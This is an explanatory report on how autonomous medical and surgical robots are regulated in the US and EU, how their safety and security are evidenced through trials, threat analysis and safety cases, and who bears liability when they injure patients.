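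The calculation also depends on the phlebotomist staying in practice. If a phlebotomist who spends most of the day supervising robots can draw blood from only six patients an hour, two of the eight urgent patients will have to wait each hour. The clinic could prevent this by having each phlebotomist do some draws by hand every week, perhaps for patients who prefer a person or whose veins the robot rejects. Nobody has established how many draws are enough, so the clinic would have to measure its staff's speed and success rate without the robot.

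Surgery is harder to cover because a hospital cannot quickly call in a surgeon who knows an operation that its own staff have stopped doing. It could reserve some operations for manual surgery if patients do about as well without the robot. If they do worse, the hospital would be asking them to accept extra risk to protect other patients in a future outage. Simulators and joint operations with an experienced open surgeon avoid some of that conflict, but they take up surgeons' time, which the hospital has to count as part of the robot's cost.

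## How a robot's safety is shown to regulators

Drills show whether a hospital can cope when a robot fails, but not how often the robot will fail. Much of the evidence on how often it will fail comes from the manufacturer, which has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell the robot.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk, from class I for the lowest, such as bandages, to class III for the highest, such as pacemakers. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA treats all surgical robots as class II, or moderate risk, following the precedent of AESOP, a camera-holding robot it cleared in 1993.

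| Route | Devices that use it | What the manufacturer must show | How the FDA can respond to more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Those similar to a device already on the market, called the predicate | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the predicate | Reject the comparison if the automation raises different safety questions |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The benefits outweigh the risks, given suitable controls | Write controls for the automated function |
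| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Demand direct evidence about the robot's decisions |

None of these routes sets a level of autonomy above which a robot needs stronger evidence. If a robot cleared through 510(k) began to choose its own cutting path, reviewers would have to assess the quality of its choices as well as the accuracy of its cuts. But the manufacturer could argue that little had changed, because a surgeon still approved each path.

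Lee and colleagues note that current robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk by having the surgeon decide what the robot will do. This protects patients only if the surgeon actually supervises the robot.

Premarket approval would require more evidence, but Lee and colleagues warn that its cost could keep out smaller companies and slow progress in specialties with small markets. They also point out that risk depends on the procedure. A blood-draw robot acts more independently than the da Vinci, but a misplaced needle in the arm usually does much less harm than a mistake inside the abdomen. Requiring premarket approval for every highly autonomous robot would therefore be too strict for some.

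### How small steps add up

A device that receives 510(k) clearance can become the predicate for the next one. After several rounds, the newest device may differ greatly from the first, although no single change was large. Lee and colleagues call this "predicate creep" and report that earlier researchers had identified it in surgical robotics.

An invented example shows why reviewers could miss a gradual loss of safety. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious complication with the first robot, and each of five successors is 10% worse than the one before:

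**2% × 1.1⁵ ≈ 3.2%**

A trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the first increase, from 2% to 2.2%. Comparing the fifth successor with the original robot would take only about 2,700 in each group. Regulators could catch this kind of decline more easily if they sometimes required a comparison with the original device, or with treatment by hand, instead of with the latest predicate.

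Autonomy can grow in the same way. The Aletta's authorisation allows one phlebotomist to oversee three machines. If each machine needed help 5% of the time, as in the earlier staffing example, a later model that allowed six would raise the chance of two or more needing help at once from 0.7% to 3.3%, though the change might look modest.

Public records don't always show which functions the FDA has reviewed. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised AI features that did not appear in the agency's summaries. The researchers did not investigate why, so the omissions do not prove that the features went unreviewed. A hospital considering such a robot should ask the manufacturer for the evidence.

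### Special controls for new kinds of robot

When the FDA authorises a new kind of class II device through De Novo, it sets special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type. They can cover testing, labelling, training and monitoring after sale.

The controls on the Anovo, a surgical robot from the Israeli company Momentis authorised through the FDA's De Novo pathway, cover the people who use the robot as well as the machine. Momentis must run a training programme and supply the robot only to facilities whose users complete it. The company must also study how well the training works and send the FDA yearly reports of complaints and adverse events.

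A competitor that used the Aletta as a predicate would also have to meet the special controls for blood-draw robots. Its robot could have every safeguard that the FDA described when it authorised the Aletta and still be less safe, for example if it accepted veins that the Aletta would refuse. Useful controls would therefore set standards for how well each safeguard works and require manufacturers to report refusals as well as successful draws.

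### The draft guidance of September 2026

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence that makers of robotically-assisted surgical devices should submit. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by an insurer of device companies, says the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre.

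According to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, the 50-page draft covers delay, system stability, control of the instruments' position and movement, visualisation, software, wireless technology and cybersecurity. It also covers sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. Problems with several of these arose in the RAVEN II experiments.

However, the draft excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, although the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. Teleoperation counts as remote if the console is outside the patient's operating room, even if the surgeon is just down the corridor.

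It is less clear whether the draft covers robots under supervised autonomy. Medmarc reports that it covers devices under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision" but describes them as teleoperated. A surgeon supervises a bone-milling robot but does not teleoperate it. The final version would be more useful if it stated which functions a covered device may perform by itself.

The difficulty comes partly from the FDA's (2015) terminology for machines that copy a surgeon's hand movements. Those terms are of little use for a machine that copies the surgeon's movements for most of an operation and then makes one cut by itself.

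The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2–3 December 2026 to discuss the excluded systems. In *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), it invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to describe their experience and help it evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the topics. Detailed requirements for autonomous robots are probably not coming soon, since such basic matters are still under discussion.

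In August the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government funder, announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some to treat strokes. Companies could spend much of that money before they know what evidence the FDA will want.

AdvaMed, the device industry's main American trade association, wrote to the FDA on 23 November to request a more risk-based and less prescriptive version of the draft guidance, according to a Targeted News Service notice. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and align it with other FDA guidance. The groups also raised questions about animal testing and simulation.

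There is a strong case for making robot guidance consistent with general cybersecurity guidance, because two sets of instructions on the same subject could create duplicate paperwork without making a robot safer. But the general guidance may not cover the physical effects of an attack on a robot, so the robot guidance should keep requirements that do, such as what an instrument should do when it stops receiving commands.

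### Security duties in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, makes cybersecurity a legal requirement for "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit. The FDA counts a device as able to connect if it has hardware such as a USB port, so a robot that normally works offline could still fall under the law.

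The law applies to all three routes. A manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the robot is sold, including a way for outside researchers to report them. It must also provide a software bill of materials, an inventory of the robot's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the inventory shows which robots contain it.

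Manufacturers must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. This does not ensure that hospitals install the patches, which requires taking the robot out of use and checking that it works afterwards.

The current edition of the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which replaced one from June 2025, covers device design, labelling and the documents to submit. These include a threat model, which describes how someone might attack the system and what protects it. The agency has also asked manufacturers to analyse how one attack could harm several patients, which is especially relevant when many robots share an update server.

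Section 524B does not require a new security submission for every older device already in hospitals. It also applies only to medical devices, and a cart that simply moves supplies may not be one. The TUG showed that such a cart can still create risks by carrying medicines or controlling lifts.

### Device rules and the AI Act in Europe

In the European Union, medical robots must meet the Medical Device Regulation before they can carry a CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a notified body, checks the manufacturer's evidence. Manufacturers must address information security when developing software and tell hospitals what protection the device's network needs.

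One European rule already takes a form of autonomy into account. It puts a treatment device in the highest risk class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The regulation lists automated defibrillators as an example. The rule covers treatment, so it would not obviously apply to a robot that only draws blood, but it could apply to a future surgical robot that diagnosed and treated a problem without waiting for a doctor.

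The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit each system's risks and level of autonomy. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

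A stop button alone would not meet that standard when the robot moves too fast for anyone to interrupt it. An automatic interlock may protect the patient better, but it is not human oversight, and a manufacturer that relies on one should say so.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires protection, where appropriate, against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause errors, so controlling who can log in would not be enough.

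Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that amendments in June 2026 postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The August 2028 date, originally August 2027, applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

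In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Device law could then impose similar duties on medical robots. The Medical Device Regulation's requirements do not depend on either date.

### What a trial without failures can prove

Both American and European regulators rely on clinical evidence, but even a perfect trial leaves some risk unmeasured. Suppose a robot completes *n* procedures without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each procedure is independent, the chance of that perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes the chance 5%:

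**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Procedures without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The shortcut gives a slightly high estimate for very small trials. SRT-H completed its task on all eight pig gallbladders, and the exact upper limit on its failure rate is 31%, compared with 38% from the shortcut. The Aletta's trial recorded no serious adverse events in 1,633 draws, so a serious-event rate as high as about 1 in 540 is still plausible. The true rates could be much lower than these upper limits.

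Even rare failures can injure many patients when a robot is widely used. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports that surgeons performed over 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. If a robot used as often seriously injured one patient in 10,000, it would injure about 310 a year. A trial of 300 patients would probably include no such injuries.

A single failure also makes the required trial longer, because one failure in 30,000 procedures would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

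The calculation applies only to patients and conditions like those in the trial. If 1% of 30,000 patients had an unusual arrangement of veins, the robot would have treated only 300 such patients. Even with no failures among them, the upper limit on their failure rate would be 1%. A major software update can also weaken the result, since the earlier procedures tested a different version.

Simulations can provide many more cases than a hospital, but they are evidence only for situations the simulator reproduces accurately. Even a million simulated cuts would provide little evidence about bleeding if the simulated tissue never bled. Researchers also need to agree on what to measure. In a 2025 white paper, SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, called the lack of clinically relevant, validated performance measures a critical problem.

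### Why counting cases does not work for attacks

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for a situation in which the robot fails and then creates it.

If a robot mishandles one in a million possible camera images, a test with 30,000 randomly chosen images would have a 97% chance of finding no failures. That result would accurately reflect the robot's reliability in ordinary use. But an attacker who found an image that the robot mishandles could show it every time, making the failure rate under attack 100%.

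Similarly, in the experiments on altered surgical video, deliberate changes revealed a weakness that random noise did not, and running more random tests would not have revealed it.

For cybersecurity, the FDA has advised manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents do not give a reliable probability of attack. A manufacturer also cannot use a trial without security incidents to prove that the probability is low.

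### Threat analysis and adversarial testing

Threat analysis starts with what an attacker might do and traces each possibility to its effect on the patient. A common method uses six categories, which the engineering consultancy Exponent (2022) describes in its advice on medical devices. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Category | Meaning | Example for a blood-draw robot |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as an authorised user or system | An outsider starts a session as a phlebotomist |
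| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | The robot uses the wrong limit for needle depth |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that the records cannot prove | Nobody can establish who changed the limit |
| Information disclosure | Exposing confidential data | Patients' names and test orders leak |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Every robot in the clinic stops |
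| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than a user should have | An ordinary user can install software |

The manufacturer then decides which threats need stronger protection. A leak of names is serious, but an attacker who changes the depth limit could make the robot push a needle too deep. To prevent this, the company might add a physical stop that software cannot move, as well as checking who may change the setting. The stop would work even if the attacker had a valid password.

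Adversarial testing checks whether such protections work. Testers receive a defined level of access, such as a visitor's or a hospital technician's, and try to cause a particular harmful result on a model or a disconnected robot. They should record whether the robot detected the interference, how quickly it responded and whether it reached a suitable safe state. After the manufacturer fixes a problem, testers should repeat the original attack and also try to get around the fix.

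A failed attack is weaker evidence about a robot's security than a successful one. If a team finds no way in after two weeks, people with more time, different skills or better access might still succeed. A report that a robot "passed" is therefore of little use unless it also describes the testers' access, the time they had and the parts of the system they didn't test.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

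A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. In 2014 guidance, the FDA recommended a version for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body automatically. For a medical robot, a safety case could connect the results of clinical trials, engineering tests and security tests, which might otherwise be reported separately.

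The table shows part of an invented safety case for a blood-draw robot.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The needle cannot go beyond a set depth | Tests of a physical stop, including with false sensor readings | The stop wears down or staff fit the wrong part |
| The robot detects a patient's movement in time | Measured stopping times with different movements | A slower response after a software update |
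| One supervisor can manage three robots | Unannounced drills in which all three need help | A clinic that places the robots in separate rooms |

The last column is the most important because regulators can use it to find specific weaknesses to investigate, and hospitals can use it to see which changes would make the original evidence less relevant. The third claim shows that a safety case for the robot alone is incomplete, because safety also depends on the clinic's layout and staff.

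The main objection to safety cases is that a company can write a convincing document without making its product safer. In aviation, for example, a British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe, and that the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

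A safety case may give a weak argument more credibility than it deserves. Independent reviewers can reduce that risk if they have the authority to demand new tests and look for evidence against each claim. A safety case still suits security better than a count of trouble-free procedures, because it requires the manufacturer to explain what would happen if an attacker got past the first defence.

### Monitoring after approval

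Because trials miss rare failures, regulators also depend on reports from everyday use. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but may choose whether to report other malfunctions. European manufacturers must collect data after sale and report serious incidents.

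Individual reports help identify dramatic failures but often miss a small decline in performance. In the Aletta trial, 5.5% of attempted first sticks failed. Suppose a faulty update raised the rate to 8%. In 200 draws, expected failures would rise from 11 to 16, which could easily be chance. In 2,000 draws across several clinics, they would rise from 110 to 160, which would be very unlikely to be chance. Each clinic might see nothing unusual, but the manufacturer could detect the problem by combining their results.

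To show regulators that a robot is safe, the manufacturer must count all procedures as well as the failures. It should also record software versions, refusals and supervisor interventions, because a rise in refusals or interventions could reveal a fault before a patient is seriously injured.

Regulators have not decided how much monitoring to require for devices that use AI. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed and other groups consider existing quality-management rules sufficient. Those rules require companies to investigate complaints and correct problems. But nobody is likely to complain about a slightly higher rate of missed veins, so robots that make clinical decisions also need routine performance measurements.

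In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). That could be reasonable for a low-risk task with a reliable safe state, since no practical trial would find every rare fault. It is harder to justify for an irreversible surgical step, because monitoring would detect a fault only after it had injured someone.

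### Updates to systems that learn

A robot that learns from new data may improve after approval, but it may also perform worse in situations it used to handle well. The FDA can authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies what it may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. Changes within the approved plan do not need a new submission.

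For a blood-draw robot, a plan might allow the company to retrain the software that finds veins but not to increase the needle's maximum depth. Each new version would have to perform at least as well as the original on a fixed set of scans, including some of difficult veins. Comparing each version with the original, not just with the previous version, would prevent the gradual decline that can occur with 510(k) predicates.

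The discussion paper also suggests assessing generative AI devices somewhat as clinicians are assessed. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, followed by confirmation in clinical conditions. The clinical stage could include shadow deployment, in which the software makes decisions but does not act on them.

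Shadow deployment could test a robot's choice of vein while a phlebotomist drew the blood, but not how the robot would respond once its own needle had moved the vein. The simulations for the rabbit study revealed a similar problem, so robots also need tests in which their actions change what happens next.

Some devices also depend on a general AI model from another company, which may change it without the device maker's involvement. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers could describe their systems. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. For a robot, it would be safest for the manufacturer to keep the approved version until it had tested the new one on the complete machine, and to be able to restore the old version if the update caused problems.

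## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A regulator can decide that a robot is safe enough to sell without settling who should answer when it injures someone. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. Professional accountability concerns who must explain their conduct to an employer or licensing body, and might lose the right to practise. Legal liability concerns who must compensate the patient and, occasionally, who has committed a crime.

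A clinician and a hospital can face very different consequences for the same death. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, overrode an automated dispensing cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative and gave it to a patient, who died. The state nursing board revoked her licence, and a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The hospital settled with the family and faced no criminal charge. Vaught had missed several warnings, but her defence argued that problems with the hospital's systems had made overrides routine.

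In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues use "accountability" differently, to mean a system's capacity to explain its actions. They suggest that surgical robots carry a recorder, like an aircraft's, that logs their inputs, internal state and outputs. Without such a record, a patient could prove very little about a robot's decisions, though even a complete record might not explain why a complex machine-learning program acted as it did.

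### One injury under three arrangements

Suppose that during a gallbladder operation an instrument cuts the main bile duct instead of the small duct leading to the gallbladder. This can happen without negligence, so the patient would have to prove more than the injury to win a case.

A patient who sues a clinician or hospital usually has to prove that care fell below a competent standard and that this caused the injury. If the claim is against a manufacturer, the patient usually has to prove that a product defect caused the injury. The details vary between countries and American states. The independent robot in the table is hypothetical.

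| Arrangement | Against the clinician | Against the hospital | Against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon at the controls | A competent surgeon would have recognised the duct | It employed the negligent surgeon, or let someone with too little training operate | The instrument did not follow the surgeon's hand, or the warnings were inadequate |
| Supervised robot | The surgeon approved a plainly wrong plan, or had time to stop the cut and did not | It gave the surgeon poor training or too many robots to watch | The software mistook one duct for the other because of a defect |
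| Independent robot | A doctor chose an unsuitable patient or ignored a call for help | It used the robot outside its approved conditions or without a fallback | The robot's decision to cut resulted from a defect |

When a surgeon controls the robot, lawyers can often start by asking whether it broke down. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) explains that a breakdown usually suggests the manufacturer is responsible, and that without one the blame shifts almost automatically to the surgeon. But a person, such as a technician who entered the wrong settings, can also cause a breakdown.

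That method works badly for a supervised robot, which can function as its makers intended and still choose the wrong duct. With no breakdown to report, people would suspect the surgeon even though the robot made the mistake. The surgeon could reply that nobody could have reacted in the half-second before the cut. The case might then depend on whether the surgeon should have rejected the plan beforehand.

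When an independent robot injures a patient, there may be no clinician to blame, and the patient would then have to show that the robot was defective. Suppose the robot injures one patient in 1,000 and surgeons injure three. The manufacturer would argue that a robot safer than surgeons cannot be defective. The patient would argue that any competent surgeon would have recognised the duct that the robot injured. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court's choice between them could decide the case.

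Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", standard contract terms that would divide duties between manufacturers and hospitals in advance, as similar terms do in international trade. Such terms could reduce arguments over who should have maintained a sensor or trained a nurse. They should not limit the claims of a patient who never signed the contract.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the classic argument, which runs as follows:

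1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers for using a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own behaviour. The manufacturer cannot predict everything it will do, and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable.
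4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. For a growing number of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer. Requiring an experienced pathologist to check every result would close the responsibility gap, but he points out that the software is meant for places that don't have one.

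The claim about learning applies to few current medical robots. Manufacturers generally train the software, test it and then leave it unchanged until the next update, so they have a chance to find its errors before it treats anyone. O'Sullivan and colleagues add that even a robot that keeps learning does so within limits and goals its designers set. They argue that if such a robot is unpredictable enough to injure people, its unpredictability is a defect for which the manufacturer should pay.

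Institutions also have control before the robot acts. A hospital chooses which robot to buy, which patients the robot treats and how many staff stand by. Its managers may not be able to predict a particular wrong cut, but they can know that some will happen and prepare for them.

Matthias's argument is weakest on compensation because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can make a company pay for a defect without proof that anyone there was careless. New Zealand's accident scheme goes further and compensates patients for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault. If everyone took reasonable care and a rare error still killed a patient, there might be no one to blame morally, but the family could still receive compensation and an explanation.

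O'Sullivan and colleagues also reject a 2017 suggestion from the European Parliament that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for damage they cause. A robot has no money unless someone provides it, and the arrangement could let the manufacturer escape liability. Matthias later emphasised corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

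### A nurse in the moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology instead.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off cooling pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Elish claims that the operators were blamed for more than they controlled, not that they made no mistakes.

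Suppose a hospital tells one nurse to supervise four robots that help patients out of bed at night, in addition to her usual work. Two robots call for help at once. She goes to the nearer one, and the other robot's patient falls. That robot's log would record the alarm and the nurse's arrival four minutes later, but not the managers' decision that one nurse was enough.

Elish describes a similar problem with aircraft autopilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that looks like the pilot's. If a robot only has to sound an alarm in an emergency, any failure after the alarm will likewise look like the nurse's.

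The hospital would usually have to pay for the negligence of a nurse it employs. She could still face disciplinary action, so she could be in the moral crumple zone even if she paid the patient nothing. Elish's article is about how people perceive blame, not how courts assign liability.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the software fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer responsible. A hospital could similarly protect its nurses by examining the robots, alarms and staffing before it disciplines anyone. If no competent nurse could have reached both patients, the hospital should question the managers who set the staffing level.

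### Meaningful human control in surgery

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (2019), Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues try to prevent such mismatches by basing the surgeon's duties on the robot's level of autonomy. They discuss levels 0 to 3 and set aside levels 4 and 5 as too speculative.

| Level | What the surgeon must be able to do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
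| 0 | Check that the robot's scaled and steadied movements match the surgeon's intention | Work too fine for the unaided hand |
| 1 | Override the robot when it resists or corrects a movement | Forbidden zones that the robot has learned to draw for itself |
| 2 | Watch the robot carry out a task and take over promptly | Soft tissue instead of bone |
| 3 | Understand and compare the robot's proposed strategies before approving one | Strategies the robot cannot explain |

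The proposal's main strength is that it distinguishes between robots at the same level. A surgeon needs to watch a robot stitching an intestine more closely than one milling bone.

A surgeon's duties when supervising a robot help decide who is responsible if a patient is injured. The surgeon could be responsible if they neglected those duties and proper supervision might have prevented the harm. If they fulfilled them, responsibility might pass to someone else. This is fair only if the duties are achievable. A surgeon cannot meet a duty to "take over promptly", for example, when a tool will reach an artery in a tenth of a second.

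Ficuciello and colleagues see another difficulty in microsurgery, where robots could help less experienced surgeons join tiny blood vessels. If only an expert can supervise the robot properly, the robot will not bring the operation to hospitals without experts.

They also allow a possible exception for emergencies. A robot might one day stop bleeding from a burst aneurysm faster than a surgeon could approve the plan. They suggest a new level between 3 and 4, where a robot could plan and carry out a limited task like this without permission. No robot had reached that level when they wrote. The patient might benefit, but the people who designed, tested and authorised the robot's response would have to be responsible for it.

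In *A human in the loop in surgery automation* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues at Leiden University argue that automation increases surgeons' duty of oversight rather than reduces it. As surgeons do less by hand, they have more to supervise, the researchers say, while other staff still position the patient and place the instrument ports.

They are right that a hospital should keep watching a robot that works autonomously. But their short letter argues this without measuring what surgeons can supervise. If surgeons' duties grow while their ability to intervene shrinks, they could be blamed for failures they had little control over, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A better rule would increase surgeons' duties before the operation, when they can still reject a plan, and hold the manufacturer responsible for movements too fast to stop.

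### Who pays after an attack?

A person who injures a patient by attacking a robot is morally and legally responsible. But the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the patient would probably seek compensation from the manufacturer or the hospital.

O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that makers of autonomous robots may have to certify that their software resists visual tricks a human would easily notice. This duty would be reasonable for known kinds of attack, but no manufacturer could promise to resist every future one.

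The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives patients a clearer claim against manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that a correction changed the original wording, which said "after" that date. Older robots remain under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

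The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. Patients must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts must consider a robot's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one needed to keep the robot safe.

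If an attacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer cannot pay the patient less because the attacker shares the blame, though it can try to recover the money from the attacker later. If the manufacturer supplied a security update and the hospital failed to install it, the patient might instead have to sue the hospital, usually by proving negligence under national law. If the attacker instead used a nurse's stolen password, the patient would have to show that a safe robot would have required more than a password.

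The directive also helps patients who cannot inspect the software. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove what the court has presumed. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions, and that business leaders fear inconsistent national rules will increase litigation.

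Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. By August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws, and Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and five other countries had published bills, according to an updated count in LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient suing a private manufacturer may have to rely largely on the old law.

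### The American position

In the United States, both state and federal law apply when a patient is harmed. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case from Washington state, shows how responsibility can be divided even when a surgeon controls the robot.

In 2008 Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci surgical robot. It was his surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, had advised new users to choose simple cases, but Taylor was obese and had previously had abdominal surgery. The operation tore his rectum, the team converted to open surgery, and he suffered serious complications. He died about four years later.

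A jury found for Intuitive in 2013. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Manufacturers of medical products can often meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor. But a hospital decides which surgeons may use its robot, so it also needs to know the dangers. The ruling binds only courts in Washington, but its reasoning would be even more relevant to an independent robot, which might have no surgeon to receive the warning.

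A patient's legal claim also depends on how the FDA authorized the robot. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, although patients can still bring some claims that a company broke federal requirements. An earlier decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), left most such claims open for devices cleared through 510(k). If the FDA required premarket approval for independent robots, patients might get a better-tested machine but lose much of their claim against its manufacturer, with no clinician to sue instead.

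If an attack on a robot injures a patient, the manufacturer or hospital might argue that it is not responsible for someone else's crime. American courts often accept this defence if the crime was unforeseeable. Attacks on hospital robots would be hard to call unforeseeable now that researchers have published ways to carry them out and federal law requires manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities. The patient would still have to prove that reasonable security would have prevented the injury.

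No American court appears to have decided a claim by a patient injured through a hacked robot. A lawsuit against Springhill Medical Center in Alabama concerned something closer to an outage. Teiranni Kidd gave birth there during a ransomware attack in 2019, and her daughter later died. Kidd alleged that the attack had stopped staff from seeing important fetal heart readings at the nurses' station. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

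### Would an independent robot need a licence?

American states license people to practise medicine and generally define that practice to include diagnosing disease and operating on patients. By that definition, a level 5 surgical robot would be practising medicine, as Yang and colleagues argued. But a pacemaker also works without a clinician, and the law classifies it as a device.

A medical licence shows that a doctor has met a standard, and a board can restrict or remove it. Device regulators can already test a robot, limit its use and order a recall. A separate robot licence would therefore add little unless it covered something device approval does not, such as whether the robot can decide that a patient should not have surgery.

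The company behind the robot may pose a harder problem, because many states restrict the practice of medicine by corporations. If its software chose the treatment and no doctor could change the decision, the company could appear to be practising medicine. The Healthy Technology Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Legislators could create a similar category for surgery, which existing licences do not include.

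For now, the most workable arrangement is to regulate the robot as a device and require a licensed doctor to decide whether the patient should have the procedure. The doctor should answer for that decision, not for every movement the robot makes. Robots that draw blood raise fewer difficulties because most American states do not license phlebotomists.

### What patients should know before they consent

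Patients need to know which parts of the procedure the robot will perform and who can stop it. Ficuciello and colleagues also recommend telling them how the robot's results compare with those of human surgeons. If a surgeon cannot answer a question about the robot's behaviour, an engineer could help. When a robot is too new for reliable figures, the surgeon should say so.

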